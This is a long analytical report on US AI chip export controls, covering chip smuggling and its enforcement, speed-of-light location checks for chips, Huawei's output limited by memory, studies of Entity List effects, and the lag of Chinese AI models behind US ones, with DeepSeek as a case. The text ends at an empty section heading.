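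The departments counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration as of mid-November. They also claimed an "eighteen-fold increase" in export control penalties over the Biden administration, but gave no totals or dates. In 2023, under Biden, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei. Eighteen times that single fine would be $5.4 billion, so the comparison probably uses a narrower measure. The penalties also cover all export control cases, including the $252 million Applied Materials paid over chipmaking tools.

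For each violation, BIS can impose a fine of up to twice the value of the deal, and a court can impose up to 20 years in prison. Smuggled servers sell in China for up to twice their normal price. A smuggler who buys a server for $300,000, sells it for $600,000 and risks a $1.2 million fine still profits on average if the chance of having to pay is below one in four. The risk of prison makes smuggling less attractive, but only to people whom US authorities can arrest.

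Enforcement therefore depends heavily on other governments. Malaysia introduced permits for shipments of US-made AI chips in 2025, and in October 2026 it seized $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Prosecutors in Taiwan have described a smuggling ring that got 74 servers into China and had another 56 seized, Morales (2026) reported in *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*.

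Tighter rules in one region can also move the trade elsewhere. After the November licensing rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Within three weeks, Morales (2026) reported in *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* that smugglers were looking for supplies in Europe. US companies need no license to ship AI servers to most of Europe.

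### How a chip could prove where it is

The Chip Security Act, one of the three export control measures in the House's final defense bill, is meant to make missing chips easier to notice. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every listed AI chip have a way to verify its location before it can be exported. License holders would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved, changed hands or shown signs of tampering. Commerce would also study further security features.

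The method that supporters usually propose relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore checks a chip in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, and gets a response in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. It cannot be in China, because the nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and a response from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

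A cheat can delay a chip's answer but cannot speed it up, so cheating can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. Slow connections have the same effect. Light in optical fiber travels a third slower than in a vacuum, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If the answer from Johor took 20 milliseconds, the circle of possible locations would have a radius of 3,000 kilometers and include southern China, so the check could not show that the chip was outside China. Operators can repeat the test and keep the fastest result.

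In 2006 Bamba Gueye and colleagues used network delays to locate ordinary internet computers whose positions they knew. Half of their estimates were within about 25 kilometers of the true position in Western Europe and 100 kilometers in the United States, where their reference points were farther apart. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but it leaves less margin for error near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a nearby server in under a millisecond to show that it was not in China.

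A chip in Shenzhen would probably not respond at all. The seller would then know which serial number to ask about and which customer bought it, though not where the chip is. CNAS therefore recommended the method as a way to measure smuggling as well as catch it. Replica servers would also have failed the check, because they have no valid keys. The method would do little about chips already in China, because their owners would not install the software.

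Nvidia announced optional software of this kind in December 2025, to run first on Blackwell chips. It has opposed making such features compulsory, and argued in August 2025 that building hidden controls into chips would give hackers a way in. China's internet regulator had already demanded answers about possible US backdoors in Nvidia's products. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (GamersNexus, 2025) describes that dispute.

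Supporters reply that a chip can sign a number without giving anyone the power to read a customer's data or switch the chip off. That is true of the timing check, and Nvidia's recent chips already carry suitable keys. But new software always brings some risk of new flaws, and foreign buyers have to trust that the check does only what Washington says. Cotton's bill also includes a study of further features, which makes the check harder to trust because buyers may wonder what will come next.

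Privacy is a smaller problem for most data centers, because the owner has usually given the address in a license application, which reveals more than a 600-kilometer circle does. Banks, hospitals and armed forces that keep their computers off the internet could not use the method without opening a connection, so they would need inspections instead.

The equipment should be cheap compared with chips that cost $30,000 each, because one server can check many thousands of them. Investigating false alarms would cost more, since chips also stop responding when they break, sit in storage or lose their connection. If a million chips were abroad and 1% were out of contact at any time, there would be 10,000 cases to investigate. Chipmakers could do most of this work if BIS made them responsible for it, but they would also have a commercial interest in accepting a customer's explanation.

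## Have the controls slowed China's chipmaking?

The controls have almost certainly slowed China's production of AI chips. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of these chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States restricts. The size of the effect is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe the chip industry that China would have built without the controls.

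### What China would have done anyway

The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. In 2014 it set up a national chip investment fund that raised about 139 billion yuan, then worth more than $20 billion. A year later, its Made in China 2025 plan called for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials by 2025. From 2014 to 2025, China's capacity to make older chips grew four times as fast as world demand and reached about half of the global total, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. That growth is poor evidence that the controls failed, because factories making these chips could mostly keep buying foreign tools.

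The research firm TechInsights reported in July 2022 that SMIC was already making a 7-nanometer chip for bitcoin-mining machines, so the October 2022 rule did not provoke SMIC's move to 7-nanometer chips. But earlier controls may have. SMIC had been unable to get an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine since 2019 and had been on the Entity List since December 2020, so comparing China before and after October 2022 does not compare a period without controls to one with them.

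The gap between SMIC and TSMC gives a rough idea of the controls' effect. SMIC began mass production of 14-nanometer chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC reached a similar stage. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's best process in 2026 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. TSMC passed that density between 2018 and 2020, so the lag has grown to roughly six years. Some of that growth might have happened without controls, because each new process is harder to develop than the last. Companies that could buy any tool also had trouble. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, gave up on 7-nanometer chips in 2018, and Intel reached its comparable process years late.

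### How much Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much wider because Nvidia's chips are faster. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's to about 23 million. Even with the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei's share is 6%.

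| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 3,200 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 |

These theoretical figures overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. The 910C has almost 80% of the H100's TPP, but McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it performed only 60% as well.

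McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, used 400,000 chips as his central estimate for 2025 and treated 800,000 as an aggressive assumption. Epoch AI's central estimate is now about as high as his aggressive one. The higher estimate barely changes the comparison with Nvidia, since even McGuire's aggressive case gave Huawei only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, but it matters more for China's own supply. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 is almost twice the earlier forecast of 450,000 H200 equivalents for all Chinese factories, and close to the 1 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies may be renting abroad.

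Huawei's 910C contains two dies, so reports that count dies instead of finished chips can make output look twice as large. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* put Huawei's 2026 plan at about 1.6 million dies. That is enough for at most 800,000 two-die chips, so Huawei has either raised its plans since 2025 or will fall short of Epoch AI's estimate.

The Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than the older 910C. McGuire saw this as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips. Epoch AI's explanation is compatible with that one: Huawei shrank each die from about 665 to 400 square millimeters so that more of them would work. A common formula for the share of working dies is

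yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

SMIC does not publish its yields, but Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimeter phone processors work. At the same defect rate, 18% of the 910C's dies and 35% of the 950's smaller dies would work, so the 950 would give about twice as much usable silicon per wafer. Actual losses are probably lower, since chipmakers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

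### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

Much of Huawei's recent chip output relied on Taiwan's TSMC, which made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. The dies reached Huawei through Sophgo, a chip designer that denies doing business with Huawei. Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company and values the wafers containing the dies at about $500 million.

These dies could have supplied every Ascend chip that Huawei made from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 610,000 910Cs, which use two. If one package in five failed, Huawei needed about 1.9 million dies, well under three million. SMIC was probably making some Ascend dies as well, but how many can't be worked out from the number of finished chips. In 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

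Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the US controls on it took effect. A 910C uses eight such stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Its estimate of that year's output depends on where the memory comes from:

| Chips made in 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
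| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM, but about two-thirds use memory that Chinese companies can probably make. In 2025, Huawei relied much more on foreign memory. The stockpile therefore inflates the figures for Chinese output, but the domestic part is growing faster than the total. The 2027 figures should be the first to show what China can make without the stockpile, though they will still include any output that depends on smuggled goods.

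### Why memory is the bottleneck

SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than Huawei can use. At the yield calculated above, a wafer gives about 50 working dies of the 950's size. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in the table need two dies each, or about 3,600 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this estimate conservative. SMIC needs much of this capacity for phone processors and other customers' chips, but it could spare a few thousand more wafers a month for Huawei.

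With HBM, though, one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expected 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. US controls on HBM stop Huawei from legally filling the gap with South Korean or American memory, and the controls on tools make it harder for CXMT to expand.

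Huawei designed its new chips around this shortage. Huawei gave the 950PR slower memory because that chip is for reading users' requests, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. It reserves HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers and can also train models.

Even the modest figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may be too high. Huawei says the 950DT uses its own memory technology but hasn't said who makes the memory. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

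Prices also point to a memory shortage. By September, Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% more than it had quoted two months earlier, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Cambricon, another Chinese designer, raised its prices by 20% to 30%. Stan (2026) reported in *HBM smuggling* that by November Huawei was telling some customers to find their own HBM. Memory is scarce everywhere, so a price rise alone would not show that the controls matter. But Reuters' sources said that Chinese chipmakers typically paid several times as much for gray-market HBM as buyers outside China did, and the controls are the obvious reason.

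With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could produce about a two-hundredth of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and about a hundredth in 2028. Epoch AI divides the gap into two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026 Nvidia's output is about 200 times Huawei's, based on a 73-fold gap in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a 2.7-fold gap in chip performance. In 2028 it is about 100 times Huawei's, as the memory gap narrows to 11-fold but the performance gap widens to 9-fold. Huawei will have more memory by then, but the weaker performance of each chip will hold it back almost as much as the shortage of memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

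In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). An earlier launch does little to raise total output if Huawei lacks the memory the chips need.

### Lithography and the way around it

Chip performance depends heavily on how densely a factory can pack transistors, and the lack of EUV machines limits that density. Epoch AI expects that SMIC will be unable to go beyond 5-nanometer-class chips before 2030 and that TSMC will keep a density advantage of about two to one.

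China is developing its own lithography machines. In September 2025, newspapers reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. That December, press reports described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was reportedly aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI does not expect advanced Chinese machines until after 2030. ASML needed well over a decade to get from a prototype to a machine that could print thousands of wafers a week with few defects.

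Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. Most of the tools for bonding the layers are outside the export controls. Huawei says that its first folded phone processor, due in 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit of area than the previous one. Large AI chips are harder to make this way because both dies in a pair must work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. If 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half of all pairs will have two good dies, but at the same defect density only 1% or 2% of pairs will if each die measures 800 square millimeters. The first folded Ascend AI chip is due in 2030. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, which is consistent with a shift of effort toward methods the controls do not cover.

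### What happened to the companies

Economists disagree about how US controls have affected Chinese companies' research, patents and sales. The most careful evidence that controls spur research comes from an older rule, issued in 2007, when BIS restricted exports to China of certain goods with military uses after dropping 18 of the 77 product types in its draft. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by almost 90%, and companies could not fully replace them from other countries. The affected companies did more research and filed more patents, including in fields unrelated to the restricted goods.

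Most other studies follow companies on the Entity List. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listed companies shrank. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that listed companies produced fewer patents, but *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports an increase. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research spending. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang) found harm at first and more research later.

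| Study | Period | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2000–2013 | Importers of products dropped from the 2007 rule | Research spending up 49%, patent applications up 41% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 2012–2024 | Similar companies not on the Entity List | Revenue down 58%, jobs down 33%, assets down 36% |
| Cao and colleagues | 2006–2021 | Similar companies not on the list | Fewer patents, of lower quality |
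| Hayakawa and Yang | 2015–2022 | Matched companies not on the list | No rise in research spending or its intensity |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | 2017–2022 | Other companies on Chinese stock exchanges | More research spending and patent applications |
| Yu and colleagues | 2010–2017 | Other companies on Chinese stock exchanges | Less innovation in the short run, more research in the long run |

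The findings differ partly because the types of restriction differ. The 2007 rule restricted particular products, but a company could still buy most other things and work with Americans. Being on the Entity List is much more restrictive and also deters other partners. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline in patents came from companies that had previously worked with US inventors.

Some measures can also show an increase in research when spending has not grown. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that research intensity at listed manufacturers rose by 16.58% in the following year. Intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue, so a 14% fall in revenue would produce the same rise with no change in research spending. The paper also attributes part of the rise to government subsidies.

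Patent counts depend on where companies expect to do business as well as on how inventive they are. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9% to 40% relative to a control group. Companies have less reason to pay for a patent in a market they expect to lose. Chinese local governments have also paid companies to file patents, which inflates the number of applications at home. Copying foreign technology could also raise the count. Liu and colleagues tested for copying by counting only patents that officials later granted, and still found an increase. Their result on research spending is less certain because it lost statistical significance when they matched each company with its closest counterpart.

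Albertson and colleagues' estimate of lost revenue could be too low or too high. They had enough data for only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, and they left out any company with less than three years of figures after its listing, so companies that collapsed quickly are missing. But a listed company may have moved business to a new affiliate, which would look like a loss in its own accounts. Unlisted rivals may also have won its customers, which would widen the gap between listed and unlisted companies without reducing China's total output.

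Chinese suppliers of restricted goods seem to have benefited. In the study of the 2007 rule, their patent applications related to those goods rose by 361%, but only from about 0.02 to 0.09 per company per year. Investors also expected gains after Entity List decisions. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025) found that Chinese suppliers' share prices rose when the United States added their customers to the list.

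None of this evidence directly measures how the controls have affected chipmaking. Most of the data come from before October 2022 or cover companies in many industries, and more research does not necessarily lead to more chips. For example, a memory maker could double its research budget and still lack the tools to produce HBM in volume.

### Did the controls create a protected market?

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that they gave Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Chinese internet companies that would have bought from Nvidia had to buy Chinese chips and help fix the chips' problems. The research firm TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS. Iluvatar CoreX, one of the smaller designers, doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips that year, according to Reuters. Castro,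 of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, concludes that the controls increasingly appear to undermine American aims.

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has said that a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies will make the country over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. The analyst Martijn Rasser told The Cipher Brief that this date was "not credible for leading-edge semiconductors". China had earlier aimed for a similar share by 2025.

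The reply to critics of the controls is that Beijing would have protected its chipmakers anyway. Its subsidies began years before the controls, and it restricted imports of the H20 and H200 after Washington had agreed to allow them. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese vendors are under pressure to cover up to 80% of domestic demand. These measures now keep much of the Chinese market for Huawei, whatever Washington allows. But the critics may still be partly right, because Beijing might have been less willing to turn away good chips if the United States had never cut it off.

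The controls on chips and on chipmaking inputs have opposite effects on Huawei, though both sides tend to treat them as a single policy. Huawei gets more orders when Nvidia's chips are restricted, but the controls on tools and HBM limit how many it can fill. As long as memory is what holds back production, extra demand mostly raises prices. That still helps Huawei in the long run, since higher profits can pay for research and new factories. The protected-market argument is therefore a much stronger reason to sell China more chips than to sell it more tools.

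Two observations could help separate the effect of the controls from that of Beijing's own policies. If Beijing lifted its import limits while US licenses remained available, Chinese companies' choices would show how much of Huawei's market depends on protection. The large stock of H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggests that many companies would return to Nvidia. Orders for Chinese chipmaking tools would be a better test of the controls. Factories for advanced and ordinary chips both get subsidies, but the controls restrict the advanced ones much more. If Chinese toolmakers' orders grew much faster at the advanced factories, the controls probably caused the difference. Equal growth at both would more likely come from subsidies and official pressure, but the controls could still contribute, because CSIS reports that even buyers of ordinary chips are switching to Chinese suppliers, partly for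 fear that new controls will reach them next.

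## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI by months rather than years. In most 2026 tests, the best Chinese models were about four to nine months behind the best public US ones. Chinese developers have far fewer chips, but they also have less money and less high-quality training data, so it is uncertain how much of the gap comes from the controls.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

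Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of tests into one score. Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day as the time since a US model first beat the current best Chinese score by more than one point. On December 1, 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was 145.3, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The first US model to beat that by more than a point was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and was released on April 16, so the lag was seven and a half months.

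A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. Other methods match the Chinese model to the nearest US model above or below it, or compare trend lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers trend lines because they smooth out the jumps between releases.

The gap peaked at 14 months in spring 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. It was much smaller by early 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, from January to May 2026. This roughly indicates China's position because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI estimates that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year, a rate at which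 an 8-point gain would take about seven months. The lag was shorter because US models had just improved faster than usual.

In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. The model looked only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek reported, but it did worse on some that DeepSeek had left out. One of these was a programming test whose questions were private, so developers could not train a model for them. DeepSeek's model scored 44% on it, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI is hardly neutral between the US and China, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

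Percentages can make the two sides look much closer. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, Caixin Global (2026) reported that same month, and in October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. Many tests have too few hard questions left to separate the best models. On one science test, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90%, but the Chinese model made two and a half times as many mistakes. CAISI tries to correct for this by estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty together:

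probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On this basis, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest US models in a test of website coding. Many people took the news as Axios did in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the newest US models at hacking tasks. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had earlier put other leading open models 4 to 7 months behind on such tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

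The gap seems to have widened again in the fall. On December 8 the ten highest-scoring models on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis were all American, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 4 points in January, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Part of the increase is due to a change in the index, which now gives more weight to private questions and complex tasks for AI agents. But the last six points of the increase came in little more than a month, as the top US score rose by seven and the top Chinese score by one. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

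All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they leave out models that US labs have not released. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations, and did not offer the public a model of that class until June. During those two months, public scores understated the US lead. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so adding the US delay to the public gap does not give the true gap. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, argues that the best internal models matter most if AI is speeding up AI research, because a lab can use a model for research before anyone else sees it.

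### How much computing power each side has

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that China accounts for 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and the United States for about 72%. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest US cloud companies, and Epoch AI found that their share had fallen over time. Smuggled chips, roughly 3% of the world's stock, could explain much of the difference between China's 10% share and the 5% its companies owned. OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

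China's largest AI data centers are also smaller than the largest in the US. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Training figures show a similar imbalance, though companies rarely publish them and Epoch AI labels its estimates for Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative".

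| Model | Released | Operations used in training | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (China) | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 144.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

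Grok 4 used about 130 times as much computation in training as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but scored less than three points higher, a gap equal to two or three months of progress at the usual rate. The amount of training compute is a poor predictor of how good a model will be.

### How a chip shortage could slow a lab

A chip shortage most directly limits the size of training runs. At the 40% rate of useful work assumed in the first section, 20,000 H100s would take a little over three months to match the estimated training compute of GPT-5 and about two years to match that of Grok 4. A lab with so few chips has to train smaller models or use less data.

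A lab with fewer chips can also run fewer experiments. Labs test new designs and data on smaller models before they commit to a large run, and many of these trials fail. With a tenth of the chips, a lab can run a tenth as many trials of the same size, so it has to guess more about what will work.

Companies need the same chips to serve users. A company that runs short has to slow its service, raise its prices or turn customers away, so it earns less money for its next model. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. The Chinese companies' models also seem to be losing their price advantage. According to Huxiu, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, while OpenAI's higher-scoring GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01. Scarce chips may be one reason, but a model can also cost more because it writes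 longer answers.

Research agents are the newest source of demand for chips. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models has risen from under 1% to 26%. The average OpenAI researcher now gets 5.7 workdays of work from AI agents each day, up from half a workday. As agents do more of the research, labs need more chips where they once needed more staff. China has plenty of engineers, but that advantage shrinks if American researchers can each run more agents than Chinese researchers can.

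### DeepSeek as the test case

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became the best-known example cited against the controls. Its R1 model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests only weeks after the full version of o1 came out. The release wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Many people concluded that a Chinese company had nearly matched the best US models for less than $6 million, using chips that the US government had meant to be inadequate for that purpose.

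The $6 million figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the December 2024 model on which it built R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said this covered only V3's official training, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which would have been about $61 million at $30,000 each. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 on 512 H800s, according to a paper DeepSeek published in 2025.

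The case against the controls is weaker still because DeepSeek used the H800, Nvidia's China version of the H100, which was just as fast at AI arithmetic and legal to sell in China until October 2023. DeepSeek's parent had also bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. R1 therefore showed that the first version of the rules had a large gap, which BIS had already closed, but not what a Chinese lab could do without good Nvidia chips.

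In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

In leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting, Liang attributes every difference from US companies in talent, models and applications to computing power, according to Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Liang puts DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind them, with about a twentieth of their computing power. The company had the equivalent of some 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

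DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused a later funding round, partly because Liang was unhappy about online reports of the remarks, which suggests that at least some of them are real. But Liang was speaking to investors, who would find a shortage of chips less worrying than a lack of ideas.

Other parts of the leak point to causes besides chips. In a transcript published by The Low Down, Liang says the gap in post-training, the stage that refines a model's skills after the main training run, comes mainly from a lack of high-quality labeled data. More chips would not fix that quickly, because Chinese companies started labeling seriously only about six months earlier. Liang also complains that too many Chinese companies are building general models, which spreads resources thinly.

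DeepSeek has been adapting its models to Huawei's chips, and the minutes describe Huawei's latest system as comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell systems but hard to get in quantity. Other Chinese companies are also moving to Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 of them. But Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

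According to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*, Liang reportedly said that training a model as large as the biggest US ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950s. At the September price of 250,000 yuan each for the training version, the Huawei chips would cost 50 billion yuan, about as much as DeepSeek raised in its first funding round. They would also use more than 60% of the training version's expected output for 2026. The controls thus contribute to DeepSeek's shortage of money, since the same computing power costs more when it has to come from Huawei.

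### Do better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

Chinese developers have become very efficient. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used less than a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored 19 points higher on the ECI. Critics of the controls argue that scarcity forced this progress. Liang partly agrees, saying in the transcript that US companies have not learned to cut costs as well because they don't need to.

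Efficiency gains do not close the gap between US and Chinese labs if both sides have them. The important measure is effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by how much a lab gets out of each one. If a new method triples what every lab gets out of each operation, a US lab with 20 times as many chips as a Chinese lab still has 20 times as much effective compute. Chinese labs publish many of their methods along with their models, so American labs can copy those methods.

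The calculation of delay in the second section counted only the growth of computing power. With better algorithms included, it becomes

lag in years = log(ratio of effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. A lab with a twentieth of the leader's compute would then be about 14 months behind, which happens to fall within the range in the leaked minutes. Faster progress in algorithms shortens the lag, but the leader keeps the same advantage in effective compute.

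A follower can do better than this because it knows which ideas worked and can skip failed experiments. It can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If these shortcuts made a Chinese lab's operations three times as productive as a leader's, the 14 months would shrink to about nine. But distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and it may transfer some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this uneven transfer as a reason why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than its other scores would suggest. US companies are also trying to block distillation.

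The gap between US and Chinese models narrowed from 2024 to the middle of 2026, while the rules on the best chips stayed strict and Chinese companies' share of the world's compute fell. This counts against the controls, but supporters can reply that restrictions take years to have an effect, because labs keep using old chips and can rent or smuggle new ones, and that the gap would have narrowed further without the controls. The gap has been wider since the fall, which fits their view, but a few months of scores on a revised index are weak evidence. Copying is probably the main reason why such a large difference in chips has produced such a small difference in public models. Copying would help Chinese labs less if US labs kept their best models to themselves for longer.

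### What more chip sales would do

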